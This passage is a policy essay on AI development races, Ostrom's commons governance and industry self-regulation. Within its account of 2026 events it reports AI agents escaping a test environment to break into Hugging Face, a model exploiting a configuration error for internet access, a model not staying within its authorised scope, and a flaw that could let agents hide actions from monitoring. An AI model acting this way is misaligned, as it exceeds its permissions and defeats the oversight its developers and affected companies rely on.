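In one case, μ and e both equal 1 and neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected utility of 0.5. But a team facing a totally safe rival does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected utility to 0.54 because the better chance of winning outweighs the extra danger. The rival then has reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until both teams are at 0.5, where neither gains by changing again. Each still wins half the time, but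 half of all wins end in disaster, so each team's expected utility is only 0.25.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for n teams. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the extra chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If this value is more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

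More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because natural ability then decides the race and teams gain little by skimping on precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas for three states of knowledge.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
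| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams can be careful while weak ones gamble, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. When teams know every team's capability, the leader has to consider only the team in second place. If the gap between them is Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so the race is more dangerous when the gap is small.

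Adding teams does not always raise the risk. With enmity at 0.5, μ at 5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first out of five.

These percentages follow from assumed payoffs and are not forecasts. The model may make real companies look more cautious than they are in one respect, because its teams bear all the harm from a disaster, while a company with limited liability does not.

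### What later models change

In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to a race between two states. They use a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, to set how much a lead is worth. If the two sides' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

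e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and over 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the Armstrong model.

When a small lead hardly affects who wins, rivals have little reason to give up safety to get one, so less decisive races are generally safer. Luck also changes the effect of openness. Two sides that know they are close will cut safety sharply if a tiny lead decides the race, but they compete less if they know they are far apart. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Whether rivals should publish their progress therefore depends on how much luck the research involves, which is hard to judge from outside. They use the atomic bomb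 as a historical example. Scientists were still publishing on fission while estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and secrecy and haste increased as the path to a bomb became clearer. That fits the model, though wartime would have encouraged secrecy anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a loser's tests can go wrong too. Accounting for this also makes the race more dangerous. If both sides contribute equally to overall safety, each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, as with any public good. In the version where neither side knows its own or the other's capability, with enmity at 0.9, each side's safety falls to 55% of what it would otherwise be, unless the race was slow enough for both to have more precautions than they needed.

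*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. When states have these options, making the technology safer can backfire.

In one example with low enmity, the leader and the laggard both deploy their most powerful version whenever its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. If engineers reduce the danger from 21% to 16%, each attempt becomes safer, but both states stop waiting. With the example's other settings, the overall chance of disaster then rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements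 reduce the risk, because both states are already deploying their most powerful version and cannot become less cautious. The model allows only a few versions of the technology, which probably makes the jumps sharper than they would be in practice.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of the Armstrong result when capabilities are public. The results differ because a laggard can deploy first in the Stafford model, whereas the strongest team always wins in the Armstrong model. If a laggard is fairly capable and has high enmity, meaning it strongly dislikes losing to its rival, it takes big risks while behind and becomes more careful once it has caught up. If enmity is lower or the laggard is very weak, the close race is again more dangerous.

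Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor a player's general taste for risk made a significant difference, so the researchers' preregistered predictions failed.

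A later analysis of data from 338 participants found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had just done so, which suggests that they copy a rival's recklessness. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback fell only on the player who took the risk, as it does in the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), so the experiment did not measure how readily people endanger others.

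### Conditions for cooperation

If people respond to what rivals do, what they expect of rivals matters as well. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were affiliated with OpenAI, work out when a company would choose to be careful. Let p be its confidence that a rival will be careful. Being careful pays a if the rival is careful too and b if not. Cutting corners pays c against a careful rival and d against another corner-cutter. The company should be careful if

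p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. One is high trust, meaning that a company thinks its rival is likely to cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs. Suppose a company gains 10 if both cooperate, loses 6 if only it cooperates, gains 8 if only its rival cooperates, and gets 0 if neither does. Cooperating is then the better choice only if the company is more than 75% sure that its rival will cooperate.

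| Condition | What it means | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | a rises from 10 to 14 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs little | b rises from −6 to −2 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival gains little | c falls from 8 to 4 |
| Shared downside | Both lose if neither is careful | d falls from 0 to −4 |

Any one of these changes lowers the confidence needed to 50%. But if c were 12, this assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people overrate the prize, underrate the danger to the racer itself and forget that racing makes opponents race too. If so, c is lower than the racers believe, and correcting their mistake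 would help without a change in the law.

Market forces also reward safety. Customers may refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it. An accident damages a company's reputation and may bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation. Askell and colleagues think these pressures, together with existing law, explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety even though they gain from being early to market.

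Customers can discipline a developer only for what they find out about. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that share the market in proportion to their speed, except that a team found to have disregarded safety gets nothing. If one of two teams cuts corners and works 50% faster than its rival, its share rises from 50% to 60%. It therefore gains on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in six. Savings on precautions and any prize for finishing first, which this calculation leaves out, make cheating more tempting.

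Customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex AI system, and sometimes the developer can't either. Many of the people at risk are not customers. A company that expected a sudden leap in capability might also care less about its reputation, since its gains would no longer depend on pleasing buyers. Askell and colleagues add that being first may turn out to be worth little in AI, as it has in many other industries, in which case companies would have much less reason to race.

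### Unilateral restraint in 2026

Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, it released a third version of the policy without that promise (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, because the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If one paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether the original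 promise had ever been meant to hold if rivals carried on.

The Armstrong model gives this argument limited support. With five teams, an enmity of 1, μ equal to 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, the risk falls from 80% to 75% if one team drops out, because the remaining four have less competition. But the model assumes that all teams are alike, while Anthropic's case depends on their being different. For its departure to raise the risk, Anthropic would have to be unusually careful and do safety research that the others would not. That may be true, but every developer can believe it of itself, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

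OpenAI did pause training, without any agreement that its rivals would follow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says that it stopped one kind of training for two weeks (reinforcement learning for models it meant to release) and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

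In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Late that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

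A company can therefore stop on its own, even in a fierce race. Shelving a model is stronger evidence of this than delaying training for a fortnight, because shelving gives up revenue. A fortnight's delay may set a leading developer back very little, as Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect if a small lead does not decide the race. But OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to act. Agents that break into other companies expose their developer to lawsuits and regulation, and few customers want a model that ignores its limits. The pauses also came after something had gone wrong, so they are poor evidence that a company would hold back for months because of a danger that had not yet appeared and would fall mainly on outsiders. Anthropic's old promise was meant to cover that case.

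OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the company blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

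A rival deciding whether to hold back too would have needed to know that OpenAI had really stopped and roughly when it would start again. Learning of the restart three weeks late does little to raise the rival's p. A pacing agreement, in which developers jointly slow the growth of capabilities while safety work catches up, would have to let each of them see when another had resumed.

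## Rules made and enforced by the users of a commons

Farmers who share an irrigation canal face a problem like the developers'. In a dry year, each would take less water if the neighbours did the same, but nobody wants to hold back alone, because other farmers can take whatever is left in the canal. Some communities have still kept such a commons going for centuries without selling it or handing it to the state.

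### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's objection

The biologist Garrett Hardin thought rules made and enforced by the users of a commons would usually fail. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it sells for, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Each therefore adds more animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedies were to make the pasture private property, or to keep it public and have an authority ration access.

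The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, objected that Hardin had left out the herdsmen's ability to talk to each other and change the rules under which they graze. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police prevent the prisoners from talking by keeping them apart. Whether a particular group of herdsmen manages to change its rules is a question of fact, which we cannot determine from the model.

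Ostrom and her colleagues read more than 500 case studies to find the few with enough detail to compare, which covered 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. Eleven of the fishing groups had no organisation, and the other 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much. In every commons that users ran themselves, they decided who could use it, watched one another and punished people who broke the rules. None of these self-run groups used the "grim trigger", a threat popular with game theorists, in which a single violation ends cooperation for good.

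Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons. His concession narrowed the dispute to how often, and under what conditions, users manage a commons well.

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful groups had in common, but gave up because there were too many kinds, including 27 for who could use a resource and 112 for what users could take. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight broader features of long-lasting systems, which she called design principles. The table gives them in simplified form, with later refinements.

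| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Fit with local conditions | The rules suit the place, and those who benefit more contribute more |
| Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them |
| Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, check the resource and how much each user takes |
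| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally |
| Recognition of rights | The government accepts that users may make their own rules |
| Nested organisation | If the resource is part of a larger system, local groups work within larger ones |

Ostrom did not claim that farmers or fishers had these principles in mind. She later thought that "best practices" might have been a less confusing name for them.

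### Sharing water in Valencia

One of Ostrom's cases is the irrigated plain around Valencia in Spain, where farmers have shared the River Turia since the Middle Ages. Rain is scarce and the river's flow varies widely from year to year, so farmers are often tempted to take more than their share. Eighty-four irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to draw up their regulations.

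On these canals farmers take water in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes what his crops need, but he must not waste any. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. The next farmer is usually standing nearby and will notice if the gate stays open too long. The farmers also employ guards who patrol the canal and answer to an official the farmers elect. Much of the monitoring takes almost no extra effort, because farmers do it while waiting for their own turns.

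Ostrom found that farmers who took water out of turn usually paid a low fine, which varied with the seriousness of the offence and what the offender could afford. Even if a small fine does little to deter a farmer whose crop is at stake, it shows the offender that people are watching and reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying the rules. A ruinous fine might drive out a farmer who cheated once in a drought and would otherwise have kept to the rules for years.

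Disputes go to a water court, which meets on Thursdays at a door of Valencia's cathedral. The judges are the canals' elected officials, and the official from the canal in dispute does not judge the case. The parties speak for themselves, without lawyers, and the court decides on the spot.

Some users of a commons can enforce their rules without guards. Ostrom, in *Reflections on the Commons*, describes the fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, who draw lots each September for a list of named fishing spots and then move by one spot each day. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot sets out early, so he will find anyone who has taken it. The fishers needed more than a decade of trial and error to develop this system.

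### The laboratory commons

Field cases cannot show which feature of a community helps it manage a commons successfully, because so many features vary together. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) therefore created a small commons in the laboratory for *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought promises were worthless without a ruler to punish those who break them.

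Eight participants each received tokens to divide between two markets. One paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The other, the commons, paid 23 cents a token minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group had put in it. The group gained the most by putting 36 tokens in the commons. Each token then earned 14 cents, and together they earned $3.24 more than they would have in the fixed-rate market.

Suppose one participant, starting from an equal share of the 36 tokens, adds one more. He gains about 7.6 cents, while the other seven together lose about 7.9 cents. Hardin's herdsman has the same incentive. If everyone reasons this way, the group ends up with 64 tokens in the commons, where each token earns only 7 cents and the group's gain falls to $1.28.

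When participants could not communicate, they did even worse than this, putting in more than 64 tokens. Ostrom and colleagues then changed the conditions to see what would help.

In one version of the experiment, after ten rounds, the participants could talk face to face before returning to their terminals to decide in private. Nobody could enforce a promise, and participants saw only the group's total, so anyone who cheated stayed anonymous. Joint earnings still rose greatly, although game theory predicts that such talk will have no effect. Most people kept their promises in many of the rounds, and when the total was too high, they scolded the unknown culprit.

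In another version, participants couldn't talk but could pay a fee to fine someone else. They did this often, although a purely selfish player never would. Some fined people who had limited their own use, apparently in revenge for having been fined. The fines reduced overuse, but they cost so much that the group was worse off overall.

Groups that could talk and then chose to adopt their own penalties did best, earning 90% of the maximum after fines. Groups that choose penalties may already be more cooperative, so this result probably overstates the penalties' effect. The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that punishment works well among people who have never agreed on its purpose.

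Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar experiment with villagers in rural Colombia, who decided how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. After the first rounds, people in five villages could talk to one another. In five other villages, the experimenters imposed a limit set at the ideal level, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for harvesting more than the limit allowed. Villagers under the limit took more from the forest than those who had only talked. A well-chosen rule with weak enforcement can therefore do worse than no official rule, perhaps because people stop feeling that restraint is their own responsibility.

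### How well the principles hold up

Studies of working systems support the same conclusion. In Nepal, Wai Fung Lam compared irrigation systems run by farmers with systems run by the government, allowing for differences in their surroundings. The farmers' systems were in better repair, produced more crops and got more water to the fields at the far end of the canal. Later work on a larger set of 229 systems also found that the farmers' systems performed better. These studies are harder to interpret, though, because farmers and officials were not assigned to canals at random, and governments may have taken on the more difficult sites.

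A forest's condition seems to depend less on who owns it than on whether anyone monitors its use. Tanya Hayes found no significant difference in density between 76 legally protected government forests and 87 forests with other owners or uses. In a separate study of 178 groups of forest users, Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom found that groups that monitored more had denser forests. This may be partly because users have more reason to guard a healthy forest.

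The broadest test of the principles is *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), which analysed 91 studies that had evaluated them directly or indirectly and found the principles well supported. An earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), covered 112 studies. According to Ostrom, two-thirds of the studies Cox and his colleagues examined confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. Some researchers who found the principles inadequate had read them as a strict recipe and thought that successful communities were more flexible. The review also led Ostrom to split three of the principles, for example by separating the boundaries of the user group from those of the resource.

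A review of this kind counts how many studies agree, which does not show how much each principle contributes or how a community that lacks one would fare if it adopted it. Researchers may also be more likely to write about a village whose canal has lasted 500 years than about one that abandoned its canal after five. Long-lived communities have had more time to build courts and councils, so some of the principles could be results of survival as well as causes. The review therefore supports the modest claim that users can govern a commons and that those who succeed tend to do it in similar ways.

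In *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, Ostrom also describes the effects of a group's size and of differences among its members as unresolved theoretical puzzles. Both matter for anything larger than a village.

### From villages to the world

Michael McGinnis and Ostrom argue in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that findings from villages apply to relations between states because the problem has the same basic structure. They add that a global arrangement is unlikely to last if it undermines local cooperation. Both points seem right, but groups facing the same problem can have very different means of solving it.

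*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) examines how global resources and the risks of emerging technologies differ from local commons. A village fishery has perhaps a few hundred users, who see the damage they do and suffer from it. The fish usually recover from a mistake, so the users can learn and try again. A global commons may have billions of users, and those who profit from it may live far from those it harms. The damage can be slow or hard to see, and some of it is permanent.

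The risks of a technology are a commons only in an extended sense. If a society can tolerate only so much danger, each developer that takes a risk leaves less of that tolerance for everyone else. Stern thinks Ostrom's principles apply here to a considerable degree but need changes. He puts much more weight on scientific research, because users can't judge the state of the resource by looking at it. He also wants independent monitors who answer to everyone the activity affects, and institutions designed to revise their rules. On a canal, the people who use the water also watch the gates and suffer from a shortage, but most people at risk from a hazardous technology can't monitor it themselves and need someone to do it for them.

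### Antarctica, the high seas and crowded orbits

Three areas outside any country's control show how much the results depend on the conditions.

| | Antarctica | High seas | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Mostly states with research stations, and their fishing fleets | Any ship that a state has registered | Any operator with a licence from a state |
| Who checks | Treaty members can inspect one another's stations | Mainly the state that registered the ship | Radar can track larger objects but not most small debris |
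| Who can punish | Each state, for its own people and ships | Mainly the state that registered the ship | The state that gave the licence |

Antarctica comes closest to meeting Ostrom's conditions. Twelve states, including seven that claimed parts of the continent, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They set those claims aside, banned military activity and gave one another the right to inspect any station at any time. A state that joins later gets a vote only once it does substantial research there, so the group that makes the rules has a clear boundary. A 1991 protocol also bans mining.

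The treaty has lasted more than 60 years, but for most of that time its members gave up little by obeying it. Mining under kilometres of ice would be extremely expensive even if the law allowed it. Fishing for krill, small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, is profitable now, and cooperation over it is weaker. The commission that regulates the fishery decides by consensus, and in 2024 its members failed to renew a rule that spread the catch over several areas. The following year the fleet reached the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes for the first time, and the fishery had to close early.

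The high seas, about two-thirds of the ocean, have much weaker boundaries. Any state can register ships, and normally only the state that registered a ship has authority over it far from land. An owner who dislikes one country's rules can register in another that rarely checks compliance, whereas a farmer in Valencia could not escape the water court by registering his field in another town.

A new treaty on marine life in these waters, often called the High Seas Treaty, came into force on 17 January 2026. If its members cannot reach consensus on a protected area, they can create it by a three-quarters vote, so one country cannot block it the way it can block decisions on krill. Companies must have the effects of potentially harmful activities assessed before starting them. However, a member can exempt itself from a protected area on certain grounds, the treaty does not bind states that have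 not joined, and existing regional bodies still set fishing quotas. Enforcement will still depend largely on each state policing its own ships. It is too early to tell whether the treaty will reduce the damage.

Orbits are the least governed of the three. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents states from claiming any part of space and leaves it open to all. Each satellite slightly increases the risk of collision for the others. A collision produces fragments that can cause more collisions, and at higher altitudes those fragments may stay up for centuries. Users have little power over a state that ignores the danger. No court could fine Russia for destroying one of its own satellites in a 2021 weapons test, which created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track.

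The economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimate the effect of charging a yearly fee for each satellite, based on the risk it creates for others. The fee would rise to about $235,000 per satellite by 2040. An operator would then keep a satellite in orbit only if it were worth more than the risk it added. They project that this market-based incentive would more than quadruple the long-run value of the satellite industry, from $600 billion according to ZME Science. Removing debris would not have the same effect, because emptier orbits would attract more satellites.

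The size of the gain is uncertain. Rao told ZME Science that the team had good data on where objects were but little on what individual satellites earned or cost, so it used sector-wide figures. The direction of the result is more convincing because it follows from the same reasoning as the laboratory commons, where the group earned most with far fewer tokens in the shared market.

No world body has the power to collect such a fee. National regulators could, because the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for supervising its own companies. Under the proposal, every country would charge the same rate for the same risk and could keep what it collected. A country that charged less would attract operators from the rest, so each government has a reason to undercut the others. The United States could charge for more than half of all working satellites without other countries' agreement,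 because SpaceX, an American company, operates them. American regulators also decide whether foreign satellite companies can serve American customers, and could make payment a condition. A Chinese network with no American customers would still escape the fee, and American companies would complain that they had to pay when it did not.

Satellite operators at least have a common interest in the fee, because they own most of what a collision would destroy, but there is still no such fee.

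### What frontier AI has and lacks

Frontier AI meets some of Ostrom's conditions. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they deal with one another year after year, so one that breaks a promise will face the same rivals again, as a farmer who steals water will face his neighbour. Their researchers also move between companies and read one another's work. The laboratory results are mildly encouraging, since eight people with no means of enforcing a promise did much better once they could talk. However, they were playing for small sums and could see the group's total after every round.

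Developers have no such total to consult, and they cannot see a rival's training run the way a farmer can see a neighbour's open water gate. OpenAI's competitors learned of its restart three weeks late. A proper check would require showing outsiders valuable secrets. Weapons inspectors have had to solve a similar problem, but it has always taken them more effort than a farmer needs to watch the gate while he waits for his turn.

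The boundaries are also unclear. A farmer on the Turia belongs to the group because he has land on the canal, but any company that can afford the computing power can try to become a frontier developer, and no existing member can refuse it entry. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. The developer cannot take copies back once they have spread, so users may come to far outnumber the companies that made the rules.

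The most serious difference between a shared canal and AI is that some AI failures may be irreversible. A small fine for a first offence makes sense on a canal because the water comes back next year. Some AI failures are also recoverable. OpenAI and Hugging Face both survived the July break-in, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards. Developers could reasonably use graduated penalties for failures on that scale, or for reporting an incident late. But if the first offence helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, the threat of a heavier penalty for a second offence may come too late to prevent the harm.

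Rapid change makes learning harder even when the damage is limited. The fishers of Alanya spent more than a decade adjusting their rules, while the fish and the boats changed little. Developers replace their models within months, so a rule that suits one model may be out of date before anyone knows whether it worked. Stern's advice to plan for revision helps if the people revising the rules can find out what has changed.

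Ostrom's third principle, that most of the people affected should help make the rules, is also much harder to satisfy. In Valencia, the farmers who set the rules have the most to lose if the canal runs dry. Frontier developers could agree on a level of risk that suits all of them but exposes billions of other people to more danger than those people would accept. Even perfect self-government among the developers would not correct this, because outsiders would have no vote.

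## Agreements among competing companies and laws that bind them all

Two American industries each began to police themselves after a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of all the others in the industry. The nuclear operators appointed inspectors who could get a badly run plant closed. The chemical companies relied on encouragement, and their programme achieved much less.

### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

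In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The companies that ran other nuclear plants saw that one operator's mistake could ruin them all, and later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, visit each plant regularly and grade its performance.

INPO does not publish its grades, but the operators' chief executives learn them when they meet, so the head of a badly run company has to face people who understand the business and whose own plants are at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment.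 Each time the NRC then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and thought the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The operators had another advantage that AI developers lack. Most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territory, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful one.

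### Responsible Care

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

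The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for what the practices had to achieve. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste, but by no set amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Each company assessed its own progress once a year, no outsider had to check the assessment, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

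In a 2000 study, King and Lenox tested whether this was enough, using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these owned about a third of the facilities.

Because some chemicals are more harmful than others, King and Lenox weighted each one by how small a spill triggers emergency rules, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's weighted total with what they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same industry.

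Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies that their data did not capture. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members kept their old rate, perhaps because campaigners had turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

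Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully than other companies did. The statistical models also explained only a small part of the variation. And the codes covered more than emissions, so members may have done better in other areas, such as preparing for emergencies.

King and Lenox think the trouble arose partly because the companies were trying to protect a shared reputation. Fishers who break the rules deplete fish they all depend on, whereas a chemical company that pollutes hurts the rest of its industry only if the public finds out. A trade association can therefore protect its members' reputation without reducing their pollution. Membership could even help poor performers avoid notice, because it made companies look alike from outside. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this as one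 of several standard difficulties, along with members who join but make no effort and companies that free ride on the industry's improved reputation.

By October 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes tend to combine pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government action with impartial checks on compliance and a forum in which members can revise the rules. INPO had all three from early on.

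### The AI industry's attempt in 2026

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They expected their companies to automate AI research before long, and warned that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The statement described a need for "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask for a pause. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

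The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In their comments, the signatories agreed on little beyond the existence of the problem. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

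Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, calling on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and proposing three steps.

The first proposal is for every frontier developer to admit independent evaluators with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety rules and report incidents as they happen. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone else did.

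In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to development. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, gives the example of a checkpoint. If a model can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer must show that the model meets specified safety standards before taking it further. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how much they let AI systems improve other AI systems. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, with inspections to verify it.

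Rival chief executives answered the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman and Musk had not endorsed the whole plan. Altman had committed to the first step, which each company can take alone, and Musk had committed to nothing.

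On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (as some reports still called Musk's company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Responsible Care had no outside auditor in its first decade, so the accord goes further in that respect, but if a bad report has no consequences, the auditor has less power than an INPO inspector, who could go to the NRC.

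Evaluators also need enough access to form a judgment. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted some evaluators, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that these evaluators have employee-like access in practice, because even companies with nothing to hide about safety have trade secrets to protect. INPO's inspectors could borrow engineers from other operators because those operators did not compete for customers. An AI developer is unlikely to let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods.

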